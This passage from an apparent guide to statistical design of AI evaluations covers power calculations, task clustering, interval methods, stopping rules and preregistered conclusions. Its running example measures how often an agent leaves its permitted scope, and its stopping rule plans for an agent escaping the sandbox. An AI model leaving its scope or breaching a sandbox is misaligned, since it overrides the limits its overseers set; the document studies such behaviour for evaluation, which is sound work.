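*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), an early guide to these calculations for language models, also warns against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. The variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. With one run per question, the total variance is still 1/4, but repeated runs can no longer reduce it.

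The same formula applies to different tasks that share a source. The preprint *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) estimated ρ for two benchmarks. It was about 0.74 for variants of one school maths problem in GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of each problem from a template, but only about 0.04 for tasks from the same code repository in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues from 12 repositories. The score on 100 maths problems had a standard deviation of 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates, compared with 2.7 points when each came from a different template. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

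An evaluator therefore needs a rough estimate of ρ before choosing m, and she can't get one from a pilot with one run per task. She could run several pilot tasks repeatedly or use published results. On SWE-bench Verified, Qiu used ten earlier submissions to predict how much the spread of scores would widen if the tasks were concentrated in fewer repositories. The prediction was within 3% of the median for 119 other submissions when the tasks came from at least two repositories. Individual systems varied considerably, and the simple design effect was less accurate than a version that accounted for the limited pool of tasks.

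Small pilots give only rough estimates of ρ, so it is worth calculating the sample size for several values. With six runs per task, the study needs 588 runs per arm if ρ is 0.2 and 1,029 if ρ is 0.5.

### Giving both arms the same tasks

Differences between tasks matter much less when both arms use the same tasks and the evaluator compares the arms task by task. A tempting task raises the share in both arms, so its effect largely cancels out. The remaining variation comes from differences in the notice's effect across tasks and from noise between runs.

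Miller gives the number of tasks this takes. For a two-sided 5% test with 80% power, it is

> n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K) / δ²

Here δ is the gap to detect and K is the number of runs per task in each arm. The variance of the true effect across tasks is ω², and σ₁² and σ₂² are the average variances between runs on the same task in each arm. The constant 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.842)².

In the logging study, the total variances are 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 and 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16. With ρ = 0.3, 70% of each is variance between runs on the same task, so σ₁² is 0.147 and σ₂² is 0.112. If the notice's effect has a standard deviation of about 14 points across tasks, ω² is 0.02, and the evaluator needs about 220 tasks with one run per task in each arm, or 50 tasks with six runs per task in each arm.

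| Design | Tasks | Runs per arm | Runs in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different tasks in each arm, one run per task | 588 | 294 | 588 |
| Different tasks in each arm, six runs per task | 246 | 738 | 1,476 |
| Same tasks in both arms, one run per task in each arm | 220 | 220 | 440 |
| Same tasks in both arms, six runs per task in each arm | 50 | 300 | 600 |

Pairing reduces the number of runs needed by about a quarter when each task runs once per arm, and by more than half when each task runs six times per arm. The reduction depends on ω², which an evaluator can estimate only by running the same tasks under both conditions. In the logging study, the evaluator has deliberately not tested the notice before registering, and she has plenty of tasks, so she keeps the unpaired design. Its sample size of 294 runs per arm depends on fewer guesses.

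The analysis has to use the pairs too. For one yes-or-no outcome per task in each arm, the usual choice is McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks where the two arms disagree. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a preprint on hidden biases in language models, bases its minimum detectable effects on this test, with 766 to 2,500 pairs of inputs. Of the 52 biases it reports, only 35 have 95% intervals that exclude zero. One likely reason is that the paper calculates these intervals with the Agresti–Caffo method, which is designed for two independent samples and so loses the advantage of pairing.

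When no formula fits the planned analysis, the evaluator can estimate power by simulation. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) describe the procedure for language research in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. The evaluator writes a short program that generates artificial results under her assumptions, applies her registered test to them, and repeats this thousands of times. Power is the share of repetitions in which the test is significant and the effect has the right sign. She can file the program with the protocol so readers can try other assumptions.

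### When the benchmark has a fixed number of items

An evaluator who uses an existing benchmark often can't add tasks. In that case, she runs the power calculation in reverse to find the minimum detectable effect, the smallest effect her sample would detect with 80% power. If that is larger than the smallest effect she cares about, she can add runs per task, find another benchmark, or register the study as an estimate of the effect instead of a test.

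Card and colleagues used this calculation to check whether the benchmarks of 2020 were large enough for the comparisons researchers were making. On WNLI, a language-understanding test with 147 items, they estimated that a new model would have to beat the best existing one by 5.3 points for the improvement to be detected with 80% power. Papers claiming a new record on that test had reported an average improvement of 1.7 points. They estimated that fewer than half of the record-claiming comparisons they collected from several benchmarks had adequate power.

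In an example from Miller (2024), sampling ten answers per question instead of one on a 198-question benchmark lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. If two models' scores each have a variance of 1/12 and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of their difference is 1/12, but Miller mistakenly uses 1/9. The correct figures are about 12.9 and 6.8 points, so sampling more answers still lowers the minimum detectable effect. The same error affects Miller's advice that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, which is based on a calculation that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. The correct number is about 727.

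How much extra runs help depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the tasks in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across all similar tasks. Enough runs can make an estimate of benchmark accuracy as precise as the evaluator likes, because the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty. That choice does add uncertainty to an estimate of generalized accuracy, and only more tasks can reduce it. NIST's summary of the publication, *New Report*, notes that two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

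If the logging study used a fixed set of 100 tasks in both arms, with the same assumptions as before, its minimum detectable effects would be:

| Runs per task in each arm | For similar tasks in general | For these 100 tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.8 points | 14.3 points |
| 6 | 7.0 points | 5.8 points |
| 20 | 5.1 points | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 4.4 points | 2.0 points |

With six runs per task, she could detect a 10-point effect for either claim. However many runs she added, the smallest effect she could detect for the general claim would stay above about 4 points, so the protocol should state which claim she intends to make.

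A minimum detectable effect describes a study's design and can't show that a particular result is significant. *MedHELM* (2025), a suite of medical benchmarks, reports one for each benchmark, averaged over pairs of models, and uses these values to support the significance of the differences it found. Each difference needs its own confidence interval. The calculation is more useful for interpreting a null result. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), a preprint on whether emotional narratives sway a model's decisions, had 20 runs per condition. Its formula then gives a minimum detectable difference of about 42 points (the paper reports 44), so finding no effect in a single condition is only weak evidence that there is none. Pooling all 14,618 runs lowers the minimum to about 2 points, if the runs are independent.

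### Estimates instead of counts

Fixed benchmarks are a particular problem when a study makes many comparisons and counts how many are statistically significant. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, examines whether a language model that grades coding agents makes different errors on successive versions of an agent. If it does, its grades could improve between versions when only its errors have changed. The main analysis covered 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 20 pairs of versions chosen in advance. Three judge models graded each version's code, and Li compared their verdicts with the results of software tests.

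Li's original plan relied partly on counting significant results. A review of the plan, done before anyone had read the judges' verdicts on these tasks, found that half of the version pairs differed too little for this count to have much power. Li therefore added estimates of the judges' error, with intervals, for every pair. The minimum detectable size for the part of the error that depended on the version had a median of 8.4 points and ranged from 4.6 to 10.1, before any correction for the 20 comparisons. Half of the real differences between versions were under 5 points, so a judge could make errors larger than the improvement being judged without the study reliably detecting them.

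The intervals also prevent a misreading of the results. In 8 of 60 comparisons, a judge's verdicts indicated a significant improvement while the interval from the software tests included zero. These are not necessarily eight false upgrades, because in six of them the tests also pointed to an improvement, but too weakly to establish it. In another case, the tests estimated the change from one Claude Sonnet 4.5 configuration to a high-effort successor at −0.4 points, with an interval from −5.2 to 4.4. That is consistent with a modest gain or a modest loss, which a table entry reading "not significant" would not show.

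An evaluator can also choose a sample size to get a confidence interval of a certain width. With 294 runs per arm, the logging study would estimate the gap to within about 7 points either way. Estimating it to within 5 points would take 569 runs per arm, whatever the p-value.

### Intervals for small evaluations

The usual 95% interval for a share p is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n), which relies on the normal approximation. This approximation works poorly in small samples, especially when the share is near 0 or 100%. If none of 20 pilot runs had left scope, the formula would give an interval from 0 to 0, wrongly implying that the agent never leaves scope. For the same data, the Wilson interval, which most statistical software can calculate, runs from 0 to 16%.

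Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested these methods on simulated evaluations with known true scores. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was lower with smaller samples. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, also contained the true score too rarely. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one for a single share. To compare two independent arms, they suggest drawing many values from a Beta(1 + successes, 1 + failures) distribution for each arm, subtracting one set from the other, and using the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

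The simulations favour the Bayesian method somewhat, because the true scores came from the uniform distribution that the method assumes. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions, and the Bayesian method generally still did at least as well as the normal approximation. The choice hardly matters for the logging study, because the methods give nearly the same results with 294 runs per arm and shares of 20% and 30%. It matters more for the pilot, for rare behaviours and for breakdowns by type of task.

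Clustered data, such as groups of related questions, are harder to handle. Miller recommended clustered standard errors, which were up to three times as large as ordinary ones on real benchmarks. Bowyer and colleagues found that these also produced intervals that were too narrow when samples were small, and that only a Bayesian model of the clusters gave the right coverage at every size they tried. Qiu found that, with ten GSM-Symbolic templates, resampling whole templates produced intervals that covered the true score only 85% of the time. Widening the ordinary intervals using a ρ estimated from separate pilot data raised coverage to between 93% and 98%, but this correction failed for a score based on success in any of 16 attempts.

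Keller and colleagues favour generalized linear mixed models, which estimate how much tasks differ along with the effect of interest. For the logging study, a simple version would be

> log-odds of leaving scope = a + b × notice + u(task)

where b is the effect of the notice and u(task) is a separate adjustment for each task, drawn from a normal distribution. Using 22 models and three benchmarks, they show that this approach can give narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages do. The gain depends on assumptions that may be wrong. The version above treats the notice as having the same effect on the log-odds for every task. If its effect varies, the interval for b will usually be too narrow unless the evaluator adds a term for that variation.

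She should therefore choose the statistical model before seeing the data and use it to calculate her power. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares human and AI peer reviews, reports a difference in accuracy with a p-value of 0.046 in a paired analysis and below 0.001 in a mixed model of the same data. The authors attribute this to the mixed model's greater power. But their model adjusted only for differences between papers in overall accuracy, so it could also have overstated the evidence if the gap between reviewers varied from paper to paper.

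## Stopping rules and interim looks

The figure of 294 runs per arm assumes that the evaluator tests her hypothesis once, after the last run. But results arrive one at a time, and she can analyze the ones she has in a minute. If she does this every hour and stops when the p-value drops below 0.05, her chance of a false positive is well above 5%. This practice is called optional stopping, and a stopping rule prevents it by fixing in advance when data collection ends.

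### How peeking produces false positives

Suppose the notice has no effect, and the evaluator tests the data after each fifth of her runs and stops at the first significant result. *Sequential Analysis*, a chapter in an online statistics textbook, reports that Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969) found a 14.2% chance of a false positive with five equally spaced looks, 37.4% with 100 and 53% with 1,000. For ten looks, McPherson gave a figure of nearly 20% in a 1974 note for doctors, as Gluud and Thorlund (2025) recount in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. A simulation in *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a chapter on clinical trials, gives 19%. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes that the chance reaches 100% if there is no limit on the sample.

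When the notice has no effect, the observed gap between the arms fluctuates around zero. Each look is another chance to find it far from zero, and stopping there means later data can't bring it back. With five looks, 14.2% of studies give a false positive. This includes the 5% that would have been significant at the last look anyway. The other 9% or so crossed the threshold earlier and would have ended without a significant result if the evaluator had continued. Five independent tests would have a higher false positive rate, 22.6%, but each look here reuses all the data from the previous ones, so the results tend to agree.

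Optional stopping inflates the false-positive rate even if the researcher checks that the sample is "big enough" before stopping. *Always Valid Inference* simulated a user who stops only when the p-value is below 0.05 and a sample-size calculator, given the effect observed so far, shows that she has enough data. After 10,000 observations, her false-positive rate was more than double the intended 5%, because a difference that is large by chance also reduces the calculated sample size. Extending a study because its p-value came out at 0.07 is also optional stopping, since it adds a second look at the data.

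### A fixed sample or planned looks

The simplest stopping rule is to collect a fixed number of runs and not look at the outcomes until all the runs are finished. It needs the fewest runs for a given power in the worst case, and the ordinary estimate and confidence interval are correct. In a drug trial, waiting can mean giving patients an inferior treatment for months after the evidence is clear. An evaluation that finishes overnight doesn't have this problem, so a fixed sample is usually the best choice. Planned interim looks are more useful when each run costs hundreds of dollars or the batch takes weeks.

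An evaluator who wants to look can use a group-sequential design, which sets a stricter threshold at each look so that the overall chance of a false positive stays at 5%. Pocock's version uses the same threshold every time. O'Brien and Fleming's is extremely strict at first and ends close to 0.05. As *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (2021) sets out, the O'Brien–Fleming threshold at look j of K, in standard errors, is

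> c × √(K / j)

For five looks c is about 2.04, so the threshold falls from 4.56 standard errors at the first look to 2.04 at the last. For the logging study, with 80% power to detect a drop from 30% to 20%, the two designs would look like this:

| Look | Pocock: runs per arm | p-value below | Gap needed | O'Brien–Fleming: runs per arm | p-value below | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 | 0.016 | 17 points | 61 | 0.000005 | 36 points |
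| 2 | 146 | 0.016 | 12 points | 122 | 0.0013 | 18 points |
| 3 | 219 | 0.016 | 10 points | 183 | 0.0085 | 12 points |
| 4 | 292 | 0.016 | 9 points | 244 | 0.023 | 9 points |
| 5 | 365 | 0.016 | 8 points | 305 | 0.042 | 7 points |

The gaps are calculated for two arms whose shares average 25%. Pocock's design needs about 67 more runs per arm than the fixed sample of 294, and O'Brien–Fleming needs about 8 more, before rounding up so that the sample divides into five equal stages. *Interim Analyses of Survival Data in Cancer Clinical Trials* (Skovlund, 1998) gives the increase for Pocock as 20%, which is right for 90% power, but at 80% power it is nearer 23%. Skovlund also found that adopting Pocock's thresholds without enlarging the sample lowers power from 80% to 72%.

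In return, Pocock's design stops sooner when the effect is real. For three looks and 90% power, *Sequential methods and trial protocols* gives an average sample of 72% of the fixed size with Pocock and 80% with O'Brien–Fleming. If there is no effect, the averages are 114% and 101%. O'Brien–Fleming is the safer default for an evaluator who doesn't know whether her intervention works, since it needs almost no extra runs if she never stops early. However, its first look is unlikely to stop a study. The logging study would stop there only if the notice had practically eliminated the behaviour, with 18 of 61 runs leaving scope in one arm and none in the other.

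A study that stops early also tends to exaggerate the effect. The table shows why. Pocock's design can stop at the first look only if the observed gap reaches about 17 points, even if the true gap is 10. In a simulation in *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, with ten looks and a true effect of 0.35 standard deviations, the average effect in the significant trials was 0.53. Corrections exist, but researchers rarely use them.

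The protocol should state the number of looks, their timing and the threshold at each. *Early Weight-Based Aggressive vs. Non-Aggressive Goal-Directed Fluid Resuscitation*, a trial of fluid treatment for pancreatitis, is a good model because it tests a similar effect, a drop from 35% to 25%. It planned tests after one third and two thirds of the patients and at the end, with p-value thresholds of 0.0002, 0.012 and 0.046. If a look can't happen on schedule, the evaluator can use an alpha-spending function, introduced by Lan and DeMets in 1983, to recalculate the thresholds from the share of the data collected so far. A look planned for 66 runs can then happen at 76, as long as the results didn't influence the timing.

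These thresholds assume that runs are independent. With several runs per task, the test at each look must account for the clustering described earlier. *Robust Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Generalized Estimating Equations* (2026) simulated such tests on clustered data and found false-positive rates between 4.7% and 6.9% with Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming thresholds, and much higher rates with unadjusted testing.

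### Tests that allow any number of looks

Anytime-valid tests let the evaluator check the results after every run and stop whenever she likes. They work like a bet against the hypothesis that the notice does nothing. Suppose she pairs each run without the notice with a run that has it, and ignores pairs in which both or neither leave scope. She starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.26 when the run without the notice left scope, and by 0.74 when the run with the notice did. (These multipliers suit true rates of leaving scope of 30% without the notice and 20% with it.) If the notice does nothing, the two outcomes are equally likely and the multipliers average 1, so the bet is fair. A gambler who starts a fair game with one dollar and cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20 dollars. The evaluator can therefore stop and reject the hypothesis when her score reaches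 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false positive however often she looks.

Anytime-valid tests let the evaluator stop at any point, but they have less power than a single planned test at the same sample size. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, reports a simulation in which an anytime-valid test detected a real effect in 48% of studies by 400 participants per group and in 92% by 1,000. A single planned test with 400 per group had about 81% power. The loss of power depends on how well the bet matches the true effect, and the evaluator must choose the multipliers before seeing the data they apply to. These tests suit evaluations with no natural end, such as monitoring a deployed agent. For a batch of 588 runs, a few planned looks sacrifice much less power.

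### Stopping when success looks unlikely

An evaluator can also stop for futility, when the study is unlikely to reach a significant result if it continues. This cannot raise the false-positive rate, because it only removes opportunities to find an effect, but it can lower power. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found that a naive futility rule left power far below the intended 80%.

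A mild stopping rule can save runs with very little loss of power. In the logging study, the evaluator could stop halfway, at 147 runs per arm, if the share of runs that leave scope is no lower with the notice than without it. If the notice has no effect, this rule saves half the runs about half the time. If the notice lowers the share by 10 percentage points, the rule wrongly stops the study only about 2% of the time. Most of those studies would have failed to reach significance anyway, so power falls by less than half a percentage point.

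Stricter rules can lead to different decisions. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* replayed a finished cancer trial under several designs. At the second look, the Pocock-type design would have stopped for futility and the O'Brien–Fleming design would have continued, although the estimated effects were almost identical. The protocol must also state whether the futility rule is binding. Only an evaluator who has to obey the rule can loosen the threshold for success slightly to recover some of the lost power. This is why *Randomization in clinical trials with small sample sizes using group sequential designs* (Bodden, Hilgers and König, 2025) found a larger loss of power with non-binding rules.

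A futility stop is weak evidence that the notice doesn't work. If both arms had the same rate after 147 runs each, the 95% interval for the difference would extend about 10 percentage points either way, which barely excludes the effect she was looking for.

### Stopping at a target precision

When an evaluation only measures how often a model succeeds, the evaluator can stop once the interval around the success rate is narrow enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute, presents optstop, a program that does this during a run. It fits a Bayesian model to the scores so far and stops testing an AI model on a task when the 97% interval for its performance is less than 5 points wide. As a fallback, it also stops when the interval has almost stopped narrowing.

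Pilditch tested optstop on nine combinations of score type and performance level, nearly all with 200 items and ten attempts at each. He completed every run and recorded where the program would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved between 57% and 97% of the attempts, and the scores at that point differed from the full scores by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most. The savings depend on how many attempts were originally planned, so an evaluation with one attempt per item would save much less.

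Stopping on precision is much safer than stopping on significance, because a narrow interval doesn't favour either side of a comparison. The main risk is stopping too early when successes are rare. A model that succeeds 1% of the time will fail 100 attempts in a row about 37% of the time, and the interval after 100 failures is narrow. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. An evaluator looking for a rare dangerous capability should keep this safeguard or use a fixed number of attempts.

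### Whether a Bayesian can ignore the stopping rule

Pilditch justifies stopping this way with an argument that statisticians have disputed for decades. A Bayesian analysis combines a prior, which describes the evaluator's beliefs before seeing the data, with the probability of the observed data under each possible value of the unknown quantity. Neither includes the evaluator's reason for stopping, so Pilditch concludes that Bayesian inferences are valid under any stopping rule.

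In the evaluator's pilot, six of 20 runs left scope. Suppose she wants to test whether the true share is below one half. If she had planned 20 runs, the one-sided p-value is 0.058. If she had planned to continue until the sixth out-of-scope run, and that came on the twentieth run, the same data give 0.032. A Bayesian gets the same answer in both cases and would find it odd for her private intentions to matter. Anscombe (1963) took the Bayesian side in *Sequential Medical Trials*, a review of a book by Armitage, arguing that error rates are the wrong basis for interpreting experimental data.

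Frequentists reply that the false positives don't go away. According to *Using Bayesian Statistics in Confirmatory Clinical Trials in the Regulatory Setting* (2023), a trial that applies the same Bayesian threshold at every look has an inflated false-positive rate, which may approach 100% as the number of looks grows. In the logging study, an evaluator with a flat prior becomes 97.5% sure that the notice helps at almost exactly the point where the two-sided p-value drops below 0.05 in its favour. If she looks five times and stops as soon as she is 97.5% sure of an effect in either direction, she will wrongly find an effect about 14% of the time when the notice does nothing, as she would if she stopped at p < 0.05.

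Both sides can accept that figure because they are answering different questions. The Bayesian guarantee averages over the effects that are plausible under the prior. If true effects followed the prior, at least 97.5% of the studies that stopped at 97.5% certainty would be right about the direction. But a flat prior gives almost no weight to effects near zero, so studies of useless notices hardly count in the average. The frequentist rate covers only those studies. Someone deciding whether to trust a preregistered test will usually want to know how often a useless intervention would pass it, and may not share the evaluator's prior. An evaluator who stops on a Bayesian threshold should therefore simulate the false-positive rate, adjust the threshold until the rate is acceptable, and register both the threshold and the prior.

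Pilditch's own results support this caution. He concedes that the principle doesn't strictly cover optstop's model for single items, because the prior there depends on the data, though he argues that the prior's influence fades and that decisions for whole tasks use a fixed prior. In his simulations of the whole-task model, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. He says the program guarantees an interval's width, not how often the interval contains the true value. He also recommends precision-based stopping for describing performance, and considers other rules better for testing hypotheses. His paper is therefore no reason to drop a frequentist stopping rule for a test like the logging study.

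### When the easy tasks run first

All these methods assume that the completed runs resemble the remaining ones. This is often false because evaluators run the tasks in file order or start with those that cost the least to run. Suppose a benchmark has 60 easy tasks and 40 hard ones. Agent A solves 90% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones, and agent B solves 85% and 40%. After the easy tasks, A leads by 5 percentage points, but over the whole benchmark B solves 67 tasks and A solves 62. No interval calculated from the first 60 tasks would show this risk, because it accounts for chance but not for task order.

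In the unreviewed preprint *ParEvalLayer*, Huang and Shen (2026) measured how early a partial run can settle which of two agents is better. They replayed completed public results as if each evaluation had stopped after 5% of the tasks, 10%, and so on up to 95%. At each cutoff, their program used only the outcomes up to that point. It could decide that the first agent was better by a required margin, decide that it wasn't, request more tasks, or abstain if the budget had run out. To decide either way, it needed tasks from every major group in the benchmark, such as each software repository, roughly in proportion to the group's size, and no more than 5% of resamples of the observed tasks could contradict the decision.

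Huang and Shen considered a cutoff sufficient if wrong decisions were rare (at most 5% in each direction) and no more than a quarter of the comparisons remained undecided. With a required margin of zero, they found:

| Benchmark | Share of tasks needed | Comparisons still undecided |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (using everyday apps) | 15% | 21% |
| OSWorld-Verified (controlling a desktop) | 20% | 24% |
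| tau-bench (conversations with users) | 25% | 23% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 90% | 24% |
| SWE-bench Lite (fixing software) | more than 95% | 27% at 95% |

Huang and Shen say the first three benchmarks reach the same decision as the full evaluation, but the last column shows that this claim leaves out a fifth or more of the comparisons. The figures for the two SWE-bench sets are probably too pessimistic, because the resampling treats the observed tasks as a sample from an endless supply, although the goal is to predict the result on a fixed list. At 95% of the tasks, the partial score's typical distance from the final score is less than a quarter of what the resampling assumes, so the program abstains on comparisons that the last few tasks could hardly reverse.

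On tau-bench they also tried running the cheapest tasks first and forcing a decision after a quarter of them. This took only 12% of the cost, but it never covered all the groups. It also missed four of the five cases in which one agent was better by more than 5 points, including both cases of more than 10 points. With only 12 comparisons among four agents, the exact rates mean little, but a biased task order can be expected to fail in this way.

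The replay considers each cutoff separately. Huang and Shen say that an evaluator who applied the rule repeatedly to a live run would also need to use a sequential test and randomize the task order. Even these steps aren't quite enough when many runs proceed at once, because short runs finish first and dominate any early count.

### A complete rule for the logging study

The evaluator's runs are cheap and quick, so she chooses a fixed sample without interim looks. She still has to plan for events that could end the batch early. Her rule might read:

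> We will launch 300 runs in each arm, to allow for about 2% invalid runs, in random order and in blocks of 20 with ten from each arm. Data collection ends when all 600 runs and any permitted reruns have finished, and we will analyse every valid run. Until data collection ends, nobody will run the scorer or read a transcript, and the progress page will show only the total cost and the number of runs that have started, finished or failed to start. We expect to spend $1,200. If spending reaches $1,800, we will launch no more runs but let those in progress finish, and we will not raise this limit. If the provider's service fails, we will pause and then continue in the same order. If the service is still down after seven days, or the provider withdraws this version of the model, data collection ends. If an agent reaches any system outside the sandbox, an automatic monitor will halt every run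 in both arms, and data collection ends. If the spending limit, an outage, the model's withdrawal or a sandbox breach ends data collection, we will call the batch aborted, whatever the results.

The blocks keep the arms nearly equal in size and the mix of tasks random wherever the batch stops. Runs in progress finish even after the budget is spent because, as with timeouts, the slowest runs may be the ones that leave scope. The safety stop can't be independent of the outcome, since an escape from the sandbox is an extreme case of it. Only actual escapes trigger the stop, because blocked attempts are part of the outcome being measured.

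### Disclosing a look

Evaluators sometimes see results early without meaning to, often while fixing a bug. Young and Matthews (2026) give an unusually specific account of this in their preprint *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* They asked 17 models to assess patients who differed only in race and sex, and did not preregister the work. For the larger of their two studies, they committed the list of models, the sample sizes and the analysis script to version control before data collection finished, and they saw results from the completed models while testing the script.

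Young and Matthews noticed that one p-value, after correction for multiple comparisons, had moved from 0.064 to 0.044 between two interim runs, although the data behind it had not changed. The script estimated p-values from 10,000 random rearrangements of the data and drew them all from one shared stream of random numbers, so adding a model changed the draws for the others. They gave each comparison its own random seed and raised the number of rearrangements to 200,000. They report what they saw, what they changed and why, and the date.

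The change is easy to defend because it makes every p-value more precise without favouring a result, and the disclosure lets readers judge that for themselves. It matters little for the main finding that none of 1,386 comparisons survived correction across the whole study, but more for the six that survived a correction within a single model, one of which has an adjusted p-value of 0.047. Readers can't fully check the account because the script's history is in the researchers' working repository, and the public one holds only the final code. Young and Matthews also disclose that they added a newly released model during data collection and raised their spending limit from $15 to $16 so that the last model could finish. The extra dollar is unlikely to have biased the results, but a limit that researchers can raise partway through does not work as a stopping rule.

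## Committing to conclusions and caveats in advance

The evaluator has fixed her sample size, test and stopping rule, but she can still choose what to say about the result. Suppose the share of runs that leave scope is 6.5 percentage points lower with the notice, and the p-value is 0.08. She could write that the notice had no effect, that it showed a promising trend, or that the study was too small to tell. All three statements are compatible with the registered analysis, and each could lead her team to a different decision.

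Even a written rule can be read in two ways. For *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), an unreviewed audit of published claims, the researchers registered a margin of 2 percentage points and said they would also use a claim's own margin "when it states one". They later applied the second part, which raised the number of claims below their planning threshold from one of 12 to five. After a further ruling they published a count of four, but withdrew it ten days later because no source had stated a margin and they had used each source's largest reported difference instead. The count went back to one, out of 11 claims they could assess.

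### A sentence for every outcome

PCI Registered Reports, a free service that reviews study plans before data collection, requires a design table for quantitative studies that test hypotheses. In one column, researchers state which outcomes would confirm or disconfirm each hypothesis.

Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM*, preregistered the wording of the trial's conclusions. This unreviewed trial tested whether two language models build more similar programs from a theory when it is written as explicit instructions instead of prose. If any criterion for support failed, Panossian could write only that the hypothesis "was not supported", followed by every failed criterion and the estimates. If an integrity or execution rule failed, Panossian had to call the trial invalid and draw no confirmatory conclusion.

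Panossian used the "not supported" sentence after 89 of 108 criterion checks failed. But one of the trial's two stages had also failed one of its 13 validity checks, because three analysis runs timed out and had to be repeated, and the registered rule required all 13 to pass. Panossian still treated the stage as valid, arguing that the failed check concerned the history of the run and not the data. That is reasonable, and neither sentence claims an effect, but the protocol should have specified which one applied. "Not supported" also covers both evidence that an effect is small and too little evidence either way, which are very different results.

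The evaluator's table for the logging study separates them. She starts at the top and uses the first row that fits.

| Outcome | Condition | Sentence in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Too few runs | Fewer than 235 valid runs in either arm | "The batch ended with too few runs, so we draw no confirmatory conclusion." |
| Effect found | p-value below 0.05 | "The notice [lowered/raised] the share of runs in which this agent left its scope." |
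| Worthwhile effect ruled out | The whole 90% interval for the effect is above −10 points | "We found no significant effect and can rule out a drop of 10 points or more, the smallest that would justify adding the notice." |
| Inconclusive | Anything else | "The study is inconclusive. The results are consistent with no effect and with a drop of 10 points." |

She will follow each sentence with the estimated difference and its 90% and 95% intervals. A result with a p-value of 0.08 is now clearly inconclusive. She does not claim in the second sentence that the notice is worth adding, because even a significant drop of 8 points would have a 95% interval from about 1 to 15 points.

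### Ruling out a worthwhile effect

Researchers often read a p-value above 0.05 as proof that an effect is absent, although a small study can easily miss a real one. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and nearly all of them based the claim on a non-significant result.

No test can show that an effect is exactly zero. An equivalence test, a method from drug research, shows whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. The researcher sets a margin, such as 10 points either way, and runs two one-sided tests. One tests the hypothesis that the effect is −10 points or lower, and the other that it is +10 points or higher. If both are significant at the 5% level, she concludes that the effect lies within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval, which leaves 5% beyond each end,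 fits inside the margin.

The evaluator needs only the first test, a one-sided version that Lakens also describes, because she would not add a notice that raised the share at all. Suppose 88 of 294 runs leave scope without the notice and 82 of 294 with it. The p-value is 0.59, and the 90% interval for the effect runs from −8.2 to 4.1 points, so she can rule out a 10-point drop. If 71 runs left scope with the notice instead, the p-value would be 0.11 and the interval would run from −11.8 to 0.2 points, so she could not rule it out. Neither result is significant, but only the first gives her team a reason to abandon the notice.

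The margin should be the smallest effect that would change a decision, which for the logging study is the 10-point drop that also determined the sample size. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of a 100 mm back pain scale, on which researchers use 9 mm because patients begin to report feeling slightly better, instead of the same, at that point. When researchers have no such threshold, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect their sample can reliably detect. The margin then depends on the budget. With 100 runs per arm, it would be about 16 points, and the evaluator could claim to have ruled out a worthwhile effect while a 12-point drop was still plausible.

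Equivalence is easy to claim when the margin is too wide. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026), an unreviewed preprint, examines whether GPT-4's simulations reproduce the effects found in 70 experiments on people. With a margin of 0.20 standard deviations, GPT-4 passed 58 comparisons, but a rule that always predicted no effect would have passed 42 of those. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) tests whether the eight models in one group are equivalent to within 5 points on a measure called fidelity deviation. The paper justifies this margin by noting that a separate, high-fidelity group was 30 to 48 points away. That gap doesn't show what difference would matter to someone choosing among the eight, so it helps that the paper also reports results for margins of 3 and 7 points.

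Some researchers avoid choosing a margin by reporting the narrowest one their data would pass. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) presents this as an advantage because the researchers don't choose the margin themselves. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) is more careful, calling such figures "exclusion bounds" and treating one non-significant result as inconclusive because its bound, 0.427, was too wide to be useful. Such a bound describes the data well, but someone still has to decide whether it is narrow enough, and they make that decision after seeing the data.

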